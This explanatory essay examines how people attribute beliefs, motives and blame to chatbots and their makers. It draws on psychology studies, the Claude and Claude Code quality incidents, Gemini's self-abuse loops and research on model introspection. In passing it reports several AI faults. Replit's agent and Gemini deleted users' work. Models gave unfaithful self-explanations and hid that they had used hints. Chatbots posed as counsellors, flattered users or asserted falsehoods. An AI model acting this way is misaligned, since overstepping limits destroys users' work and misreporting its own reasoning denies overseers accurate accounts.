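The 231 participants, who all supported legal medical marijuana, each watched a one-minute video of a speech for or against it. The speaker was either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot. The researchers told some participants that the speaker had chosen the position and others that someone had assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes" on a scale from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

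| Speaker and speech | Rating if chosen | Rating if assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Human, for | 5.72 | 5.31 |
| Human, against | 3.81 | 4.00 |
| Robot, for | 5.91 | 5.63 |
| Robot, against | 2.62 | 2.48 |

Assigning the position made little difference, whether the speaker was a robot or a human. People took the robot's opposition as sincere more than they did the human's, and they were more confident about what the robot believed than about what the human believed (4.95 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale).

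Edwards and Edwards offer a charitable explanation for what looks like a serious misunderstanding of a programmed machine. People may think that a robot's programming is its attitude, with no private opinion behind it that could differ. If so, "it truly opposes legalisation" means little more than "someone set it to oppose legalisation". Participants evidently noticed the assignment, because they formed a better impression of the robot when someone had assigned it the unpopular position (4.71) than when the robot had chosen that position itself (3.91).

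Participants may also have used background knowledge to judge the human speaker. About nine in ten Americans support legal medical marijuana, so a stranger who argues against it on camera may well support it in private. There are no comparable figures for robots, so participants could judge the robot only by its speech.

Neither explanation requires participants to think that the robot *chose* its position. The experiment shows that people will infer an attitude from a machine's words even after learning that someone else picked those words. A user who knows that her chatbot is playing a surly character might likewise say that it dislikes her, though she might mean only that the character does.

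### Whether a chatbot that gives a false answer has lied

Users often complain that a chatbot "lied". In the standard account, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intent to deceive the listener. In an early experiment, Coleman and Kay varied these three features and found that whether people called something a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it to be false, and least on whether it was actually false.

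Kneer (2020), in *Can a robot lie?*, tested whether people apply the same concept of lying to robots as to humans. His final sample of 333 people read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that makes its own decisions. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken replies that she is not in the hotel. In one version this is false, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his answer is accidentally true.

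When the answer was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was human or a robot. When Ken believed the answer was false but it happened to be true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had. In all four versions, around 80% or more said that Ken intended to deceive.

Readers of Kneer's story know what Ken thinks, but a chatbot's user has no such information about a false answer. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that she may stop paying rent after seven days without heating, and no such law exists. A model can produce this answer simply because it resembles the legal advice in its training text. To call the answer a lie in the ordinary sense, she would need some evidence that the model had the correct rule available and intended to mislead her.

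She could look for such evidence. If the chatbot gives the same wrong rule to someone posing as a landlord, a mistake is the more likely explanation. If its working notes state the correct rule but its answer contradicts them, the charge becomes much more plausible. If its answer changes to suit each questioner, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model can learn in training to agree with people without aiming to deceive them.

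Dwyer used the word "gaslit" for Claude Code's false claim that he had written the instruction to publish, which is a more serious accusation than "lied". If the transcript labelled that instruction as the user's, the tool's reply was false but matched the record it had received. The tool would then resemble a colleague who has misread an email and sincerely insists that you sent it, which can do real damage and be infuriating to argue with but isn't gaslighting.

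Some users may say "lied" for any confident falsehood. Coleman and Kay's result suggests that many others mean the system knew its statement was false, although they can't observe what it believed. They may reason that a system that knows so much must have known this too. Fluent answers make this reasoning tempting, because a person who writes confidently about housing law has usually read about it.

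### From written stories to real faults

Most of these experiments tell participants that there is an agent with beliefs or motives, but whether there is one is the hardest question for a chatbot user. Participants read that Ken "thinks" the manager is in, that the chairman knows about the environment, and that the politician has exactly two motives. Even the robot version of Ken is described as able to make decisions. The results are a fair guide to how people reason once they accept that there is an agent with beliefs, but we can't use them to estimate how many users would accept this after a real fault.

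The questions can add to the problem by requiring participants to judge intentions or beliefs even if they would never have raised them. Kneer asked a yes-or-no question about whether Ken intended to deceive the guest, and Edwards and Edwards asked what a robot truly believes. Malle's coding scheme avoids this because researchers can apply it to whatever people write in their own words, including forum complaints.

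Unlike someone reading a story, a user facing a real fault may also be under pressure because she has lost work or needs an answer within minutes, and people in a hurry are more willing to see purposes in events. But she can also repeat the question or start a new conversation, which a reader of Kneer's story can't do. It isn't obvious which difference matters more. Kneer calls for laboratory experiments in which robots actually deceive people.

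Even a sincere statement about a machine's mind may have little effect on what a person does. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, found that a robot's display changed what people said about its mind but not how they acted in a game. The tenant might tell a friend that the chatbot lied to her about the law, then cook from its recipe without checking the quantities.

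## Whether the model, its maker or the user gets the blame

A user who explains a malfunction by a motive also has to decide whose motive it was. If the tenant decides that the message about rent was meant to start a quarrel with her landlord, she might suspect the chatbot, or the company that sells it, perhaps because customers with disputes keep typing. She might even blame herself, since she brought up the landlord and may have sounded ready for a fight.

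Blame doesn't always imply a motive, though. A driver can blame the ice for a crash without thinking the ice intended it. When the tenant says the extra message is the chatbot's fault, she may mean only that the chatbot produced it, or that the chatbot did something wrong and should be held accountable.

### Causes and culprits

In an early interview study, *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) separated these two meanings by asking people for their reasons. They interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imaginary accidents. In one, a computer error exposes a cancer patient to too much radiation. In the other, an error leads a program to reject a qualified job applicant. Most of the students (79%) said that computers can make decisions, and 45% said that computers have intentions, but only about 21% consistently blamed the computer for the accidents. So some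 students attributed intentions to computers without consistently blaming them.

Students who blamed the computer cited its part in the events that led to the harm in 96% of their justifications. When students blamed the designers, operators or administrators, they said in 80% of their justifications that these people had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So students mostly blamed the computer for being a cause of the harm, but blamed the designer for not having done better. However, at most six of the 29 students blamed the computer, and all 29 were studying how programs work.

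People who lose money to a talking robot seem to blame it in a stronger sense. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a researcher secretly controlled from another room. After some small talk, each student had two minutes to find at least seven items for a $20 prize. Everyone succeeded, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Most students argued with it and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington press release *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

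In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They judged it more accountable than a vending machine but less accountable than a person. A vending machine that keeps your money causes your loss just as much as Robovie caused theirs, so if the students had been talking only about causes, they would have had little reason to treat the two differently.

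Even this stronger kind of blame did not require believing that the robot was conscious. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half of the students thought Robovie was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions. Since 26 students held it accountable and 20 thought it was conscious, at least six blamed a robot they did not consider conscious. The number could be much higher, because some of the 20 may not have blamed it.

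Robovie's manner may have contributed. It said things like "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that", which implied that the student had made the mistake. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, cites a finding that people prefer robots that blame themselves for a mistake to robots that blame the person or the team.

### Control and autonomy

People tend to take credit when things go well and blame something else when they don't, which psychologists call the *self-serving bias*. Computers are convenient to blame because they can't be offended. In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) tested when people show this bias with computers. Their experiment with 80 people varied whether the computer's personality resembled the user's, how much control the user had, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

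After a bad outcome, people who had worked with a similar computer were less likely to blame it and more likely to blame themselves than people who had worked with a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they were more likely to credit the computer. People with more control were more likely to attribute both good and bad outcomes to themselves.

Chatbot users control the prompt but not the reply. A user who gets a bad letter may well conclude that she wrote a bad prompt, and companies encourage this by publishing advice on how to write prompts. She is less likely to blame herself for role bleed, because she didn't ask for it. If Moon and Nass's result carries over to chatbots, she should blame a chatbot less if it has picked up her tone and opinions than if its manner grates on her.

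Machines also differ in how much control they have. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) tested how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect attribution, and several teams have since studied autonomy again. According to NC State's announcement of an experiment by Caleb Furlough and colleagues, people usually blamed the robot for an error if they had learned that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. If they had learned that a human was operating it, they blamed the human. *Who is responsible?* describes the same experiment a little more cautiously, reporting that an autonomous robot received almost as much blame as the human, and a non-autonomous one about as much as the surroundings.

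The evidence is mixed. *Who is responsible?* also cites a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have *less* agency, whether these were humans, computers or robots. The students in Friedman and Millett's study were no more likely to blame a radiation computer that ran by itself than one that a doctor oversaw, but so few blamed the computer at all that a difference would have been hard to detect.

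It may also be difficult to change how autonomous an AI system seems just by describing it differently. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a failed attempt to do this, so the researchers dropped that part of the experiment. They found that how much people blamed an AI system depended mainly on their view of such systems in general, and only slightly on how harmful the outcome seemed. Blame of the developer was more closely associated with judgements of unfairness, and blame of the user with judgements of harm. One person can therefore blame the system, the developer and the user for the same event on different grounds.

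### When the model takes blame from the company

If people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, its maker might benefit. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, investigated this in three studies based on real incidents, such as software that gave photographs racist labels. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants said how much they blamed the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For some participants, the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby.

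People who saw more of a human mind in the AI blamed it more. They also tended to blame the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame among the candidates. A larger share for the AI then had to come out of someone else's, even if the participant was just as angry with the company. The result therefore applies better to lawsuits, where the parties may have to split a sum, than to how angry customers feel. Joo warns that companies could misuse AI as a moral scapegoat.

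### Users' theories about who is manipulating them

*Dark patterns* are software designs that trick people into doing what a business wants, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. People who notice one usually blame the company, but they are less sure whom to blame when a chatbot manipulates them. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 29 or younger, most of whom used chatbots at least several times a week. Each participant read 11 scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request. Participants who noticed manipulation then said who was responsible for it.

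Whom participants blamed depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot produced a list of made-up references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. This is probably because a fake counsellor looks like a product that somebody decided to offer, whereas a made-up reference looks like a fault inside the model. When the chatbot flattered the user about her intelligence, six people blamed the user, and one participant complained that users "just blindly trust" what they read.

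Participants who blamed the model were often saying very little about its mind. One said that "the model itself might have bias", and another said that it was the model's nature to respond to input. In Malle's terms these are causes, and they resemble the explanations that Friedman and Millett's students gave 30 years earlier. Other participants described a purpose without saying whose it was. One who described a fawning chatbot as "echoing your view so you stay engaged" could have meant that the chatbot wanted company or that its maker wanted more traffic.

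Shi and colleagues describe the folk theories behind these judgements. Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it only predicted text. Others accepted that it had no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. The researchers think these theories influence whom people blame. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how many participants held each theory or whom those participants blamed.

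The interviews also made it easy to blame someone. Participants chose between two replies and had to say whether either was manipulative. If they noticed nothing, the interviewer explained what kind of manipulation the scenario contained. The interviewer gave the model, the company and the user as examples of who might be responsible. Even so, a few people blamed nobody, and one said, "I don't know who to blame". Another thought the company's disclaimers put it in a "grey area".

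Accusing the company can also mean two things. A company might train its chatbot to flatter people because flattered customers stay longer. Or it might train the chatbot on people's ratings of its answers and, because people rate flattering answers highly, produce a flattering chatbot without planning to. Shi and colleagues count both as dark patterns because they are interested in the effect on the user. The difference matters to someone trying to explain the flattery, since only the first company had a motive for it.

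### The Claude complaints of August and September 2025

An accusation against a company is easier to check than one against a model, because managers clearly have beliefs and desires, and a company can publish dates, settings and test results. Anthropic has twice published explanations in response to complaints that it had made Claude worse on purpose.

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately giving them poorer answers to save money (Willison, 2025). On 9 September, Anthropic confirmed in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that two bugs had affected some answers. It also stated that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

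The full explanation followed on 17 September and named three bugs, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which corrupted token generation in several models for between four days and just over a week. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for those chips. It disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens and affected a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

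The routing error helps explain why the complaints were so heated. It affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). But about 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so someone's later requests tended to go to the same place as the earlier ones. One programmer could have had problems all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing, and she could easily have thought the company had singled her out.

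Anthropic was slow to diagnose the problem. Its own tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported (Willison, 2025). The delay must have made users more suspicious, because from outside, a company that is slow to find a fault for such reasons looks much like one that is hiding it.

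The users correctly noticed that Claude had got worse, but they were wrong about the cause. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic had good reason to blame bugs rather than a deliberate choice. But the account gives specific dates, models and hardware, and it includes code. A policy of saving money at busy times would also be unlikely to cause a compiler fault in one small model.

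Anthropic still deserved some blame, of the kind that Friedman and Millett's students gave to people. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. That is a charge of carelessness, which doesn't require a motive.

### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

About six months later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April 2026 Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company again found three causes, but this time two of them were changes it had made on purpose.

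| What changed | Dates | Did Anthropic intend the change? | Did it expect worse answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| The software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | No, it meant to do this once, after an idle hour | No |
| An instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Yes | No |

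*Reasoning effort* controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up customers' allowances faster. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

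Anthropic also limited the length of Claude's responses deliberately, but did not foresee the damage. The new instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

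The suspicion that Anthropic had knowingly made Claude Code worse was therefore partly right. For about a month, the company used a default setting that it expected to lower the quality of answers slightly. But it said it chose the setting for speed and customers' usage allowances, and a bug caused the forgetfulness and repetition that users complained about. Shorter reasoning also uses less computing, so saving money could have been another reason, but Anthropic's account contains no mention or evidence of this.

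Anthropic says in the same post, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Whether that is true of the effort setting depends on what "intentionally" means. By the conditions that Malle and Knobe collected, the company did not lower the quality intentionally, because it had no desire for worse answers. But most people called the chairman's harm to the environment intentional although he wanted only the profit, and Anthropic likewise foresaw a drawback and accepted it. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the chairman said that he didn't care about the harm, and the company expected its users to benefit on balance. Anthropic's statement is also only about its "models", and their weights had not changed. That distinction would hardly have comforted users whose code had got worse, but Willison made a similar one when he concluded that the complaints were well founded but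 that the models were not to blame.

Some users told Fortune's reporters or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". Dwyer had used the word about Claude Code itself, but these users meant the company, and one accused it of pretending that nothing was wrong. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from its staff. If this account is right, much of the company's early reassurance was probably sincere but mistaken. That defence is weaker for the effort setting, which the company knew it had lowered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users also objected to changes made without notice.

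In both episodes, users had good evidence that the answers had got worse, but they needed separate evidence that a deliberate decision was the cause. The second episode therefore doesn't show that the users of 2025 were right. But a company's record does affect how likely such a decision is, so someone who knows that Anthropic once accepted slightly worse answers for more speed can reasonably give that explanation more weight the next time Claude's answers seem worse.

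Users in 2026 could have tested some of the explanations. Raising the effort setting to high would have undone the first change. Starting a new session would have stopped the forgetfulness, at least until the session had been idle for an hour. Sending the same request directly to the model through Anthropic's API, which none of the changes affected, would have shown that the problem was in the product around the model. Each test could have located a cause, but users could have learned why Anthropic lowered the setting only from the company's own account or its internal records.

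## When the faulty output speaks of feelings and motives

A driver who thinks her car won't start because it is sulking has to come up with that motive herself. The car gives her little information beyond perhaps a warning light, which an engineer wired to a particular sensor. A language model's faulty output can already sound sulky, and if it doesn't, the user can ask for an explanation and get one in seconds. The model produces both the sulky wording and the explanation by extending the transcript, as it produces everything else, so neither has the warning light's built-in connection to a cause.

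### Gemini in the summer of 2025

In June 2025 the engineer Duncan Haldane posted screenshots of Google's Gemini failing at a programming task. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) quotes the output: "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool". Futurism reported that Gemini also wrote that it was deleting the project and that Haldane should find "a more competent assistant". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* adds that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

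The best-known case came a month later. A Reddit user called Level-Impossible13 was building a compiler and left Gemini to fix a bug in the code editor Cursor while they were away. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* goes through the log. After its first repair, Gemini described itself as "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error, and after four more it wrote "the moment of truth" and then immediately "I am defeated". Its comments got gloomier over more than 20 further attempts. It called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man", and wrote that it was going to have a stroke. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a passage in which Gemini writes that the next test will work and that it will be "free from this torment".

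In the final report, Gemini apologised and called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet, the universe and all possible and impossible universes. Then it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

Haldane wrote that Gemini was "torturing itself" and that he was becoming concerned about AI welfare. He began encouraging the model, which he called "wholesome prompting", and was impressed with the results. Others joked about impostor syndrome or welcomed Gemini as "one of us", and one called it the most human thing they had seen an AI do. A commenter quoted by Engadget gave a design explanation for the outputs, saying Gemini had trained on the writing of people who say such things when they can't fix their code. The jokes are poor evidence of what anyone believed, but Haldane's comments are better evidence because he also changed how he treated the model.

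On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson later told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already shipped updates to address it. Gemini is so large that just under 1% of its traffic could still be a great many conversations. It is also unclear from the statement whether the figure counts endless loops, self-abuse, or only cases with both.

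### What "infinite looping bug" explains

The label accounts well for the 86 copies, since a loop in which each repetition makes the next more likely could produce them without any mounting despair. The list of universes looks like an earlier stage of the same process, when "I am a disgrace to" kept recurring but the ending still changed.

The loop explanation accounts less well for what came before. A stuck loop repeats the same output, but over some 30 attempts at the bug, Gemini kept insulting itself in new ways, such as calling itself a "monument to hubris." The repeated debugging doesn't explain the insults either. It could be called a loop, since each failed test led to another repair, but plenty of software retries a failed task without insulting itself. The label fits Haldane's session worst, because Gemini gave up instead of continuing to try.

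The label "looping bug" also doesn't explain why the repeated sentence was about disgrace, since a loop can just as easily repeat a line about sorted pairs. People who saw the robot iCub stuck between two piano keys had only the repetition to interpret, and it looked like a jammed machine. Gemini's repeated sentence was also a statement about the speaker, and we ordinarily learn that someone is unhappy from such statements. A worried user probably wants to know why Gemini produced the sentence at all, and the label explains only why it appeared 86 times.

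### Why Gemini wrote those words

Human programmers probably did supply the vocabulary, as Engadget's commenter said, but other companies' models train on much the same kind of text and rarely break down like this. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared nine models from seven families, including Google's Gemini and its open models, Gemma. They gave each model a task, often a number puzzle with no solution, and repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. Another AI model rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown.

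After eight rounds, over 70% of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained a response rated 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became self-critical, apologising for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle, but it stayed coherent.

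To find where the difference came from, the researchers compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after post-training by having each version continue the opening of a response. Before post-training, all three expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. From a neutral opening, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

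So the training text makes such language available, and later training affects how readily a model uses it. *Gemma Needs Help* can't identify which part of Google's training was responsible, and nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on Gemini because its weights are closed. *The Pain Axis* (2026) gives another sign that the language is widely available. Its researchers gave many models a neutral prompt ending "I feel:" and pushed their activations along a direction associated with pain. At medium strengths, the models' distress tended to become a string of first-person statements, with phrases such as "I am a failure" and "a waste of space". Models from several companies did this, and they hardly mentioned the body.

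Soligo and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated responses with calm responses to the same puzzles and trained the model to prefer the calm ones. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, with no loss of ability in mathematics or reasoning. But when the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extreme spiral of frustration, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. Despairing text in the transcript evidently makes more of it likely, which may be how Gemini's log went from cautious optimism to talk of a stroke.

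Their work also partly supports Haldane's "wholesome prompting". Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that puzzles were nothing personal cut its average frustration from 4.3 to 2. Kind words make the transcript calmer, which makes calmer text more probable whether or not the model feels anything. But someone who comforts the model and sees it recover could easily take this as proof that it needed comfort.

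None of this settles whether Gemma or Gemini had something like a feeling. The researchers say that their behavioural evidence fits coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or patterns learned from human writing. They found that the remedy reduced signs of negative emotion inside Gemma's network as well as in its words, so it seems to have done more than teach Gemma to avoid certain phrases. Kilpatrick may well be right that Gemini was not having a bad day, but a loop doesn't show that he is.

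### Asking "why did you do that?"

The tenant's chatbot wrote her next message without describing itself. Suppose she asks, "Why did you write my message for me?" The transcript that the model continues contains the invented message but no mention of its true cause, the missing stop rule that let it through.

Her question also assumes that "you" had a reason. In human writing, people usually answer such a question with a purpose or an apology, so the model is likely to produce something like "I was trying to anticipate your next question, and I'm sorry for overstepping." That answer becomes part of the transcript. If she then asks whether it does this to everyone, the model is continuing a conversation in which the assistant oversteps, and it can add details to that story without any new information about the fault.

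A user could paste the conversation into a different company's chatbot and ask why the first one malfunctioned. If the second chatbot's explanation is equally convincing, the first didn't need inside knowledge to produce its own.

The same problem arose after a much more serious failure in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent wiped out a company's work during a 12-day experiment and then explained that it had "panicked". In Malle's scheme, panic is a cause and not a reason, since nobody panics in order to delete something. The word therefore makes the deletion sound like an accident, and the agent sound more like a frightened junior employee than a saboteur. A junior employee's claim to have panicked would be informative, because she would remember her heart racing. The agent, however, had a transcript containing a destructive command and a user demanding to know why, and "I panicked" is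 a likely continuation of such a transcript whatever caused the command.

The claim that an agent panicked can be tested. A person who panics does worse under pressure than when calm, so an engineer could replay the session many times, with and without whatever supposedly alarmed the agent, and count the deletions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this method to ordinary errors. In its main example, a model explains a short piece of code that generates random numbers, works through each step correctly, and then states the wrong range about 87% of the time. The researchers change one thing in the prompt at a time, measure whether that rate moves, and list which causes the experiments support and which they refute. They then train the model to give this list when asked why it made the error. The resulting self-explanation can be accurate, but only because the researchers had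 already run the experiments.

### The ChatGPT Voice exchange

In September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it answered three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the video, in which ChatGPT spelled out the word with all four e's and repeated that there are three. After about five rounds it said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

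It had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee told Husk that this was wrong. Voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can *delegate*, or pass a question to a more powerful model, but had not done so here. Husk asked why it wouldn't delegate when a user was disputing the answer, and the employee called this a good point.

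Unlike "it wants to be right", the employee's routing explanation involves no motives and suggests a repair, which is to have the system delegate when the user objects. But like Google's label, it is incomplete. It explains why a weaker model was answering but not why that model stuck to its answer. One possibility is that after the assistant has said "three" four times in a conversation, a fifth "three" becomes more probable. That would explain the stubbornness without assuming pride, though nobody has tested it on this exchange.

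The false claim about GPT-6 may be the more useful warning. Which model is running is a plain fact that raises no question about feelings, and the system still got it wrong. A model can state its own name correctly only if its training or instructions supply that name.

### How well self-explanations track causes

People's reports about their own minds are unreliable too. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models to patients with certain brain lesions who *confabulate*, giving plausible but false explanations that they sincerely believe. But human reports aren't entirely made up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2021 study with a brain-computer interface in which people's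 reports of their decisions drew on both internal evidence and misleading feedback, and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. The important question is therefore how much of a report is based on internal evidence.

When language models make ordinary errors, their explanations often seem to reveal very little about the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in a multiple-choice prompt. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but when asked to explain a choice, they generally justified it on other grounds. In another experiment, researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

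A self-explanation can also be very self-critical without being more accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge the age of writers, told them the correct answers and collected their explanations. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" about its own reasoning in 68 of its 114 sessions. In a separate blind test, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. This matters to users who get a frank confession from a chatbot, because frankness makes us believe people.

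In all these tests, nobody knows exactly what was going on inside the model. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting a known concept. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern representing the word, which Lindsey added to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model then had to say whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so that it couldn't infer the word from its own output.

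Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even successful answers included details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and suspects the model may have made up.

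With these figures, only a yes is informative. Suppose that the experimenter injects a word in half of 100 trials and that every failure is a denial. The model would then deny an injection in all 50 trials without one and in 40 of the 50 trials with one. After a denial, there would still be a 44% chance that the model had missed an injected word.

Before asking a chatbot what is wrong, users also don't tell it that thoughts may have been injected into it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

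Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns whether a model "meant" what it wrote. The researcher put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. The model's answer described the word as an accident. When the researcher also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the answer described the word as intended. The answer therefore depended on something internal and not just on the text. The claim of intent was still wrong, because the researcher had chosen the word in both cases. A statement by the tenant's chatbot that it meant to write her message could likewise have a real internal basis and still misidentify the cause.

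Later work has disputed what these results show. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's effect. The Claude models in Lindsey's tests might have done better, but outsiders could not run the experiment on them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where the model locates it, which supports a causal link at least for that task.

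Training can strengthen the link between a model's self-reports and its internal state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) worry that a model may report its internal state correctly only by relying on a clue that happens to correlate with it. They trained models on cases in which they had changed the internal signal directly, and the models' reports became more accurate, including on unfamiliar data. They conclude that introspection with a real causal basis is possible but not guaranteed. All these experiments concern single words or signals that a researcher controls, which is a much simpler case than asking why an agent deleted someone's files.

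### When journalists quote the model

A self-explanation reaches far more people once a headline repeats it. Landymore's article reports the OpenAI employee's correction, but its headline describes ChatGPT as trying to "gaslight" the user, and in the text ChatGPT "snaps" and "sulks". Reporters also interview models about their own faults. In *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*, Thompson (2026), frustrated with using Google's AI, questioned it instead of swearing at it. The headline presents output that a journalist asked for as if it were a whistleblower's testimony.

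A chatbot's reassuring answer about its own malfunction deserves no more trust than its confession. For Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025), a reporter asked Gemini about its self-loathing, and it replied that it was an AI without feelings. When the reporter mentioned the posts, Gemini acknowledged them and the news coverage, and said the cause was an infinite looping bug that Google was working to fix. Kilpatrick had published the same explanation the day before. Gemini was most likely repeating it, but a reader could mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

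The clearest case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and girls, Newsweek reported that Grok "apologizes" and CNBC reported that it was fixing its safeguards. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traces the story to Reuters, which had asked xAI for comment and received only its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters journalists then found a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret and announced that xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had written the post because a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". Reuters later amended its story, but other outlets had already adapted it, and The Guardian attributed the promised improvements to xAI.

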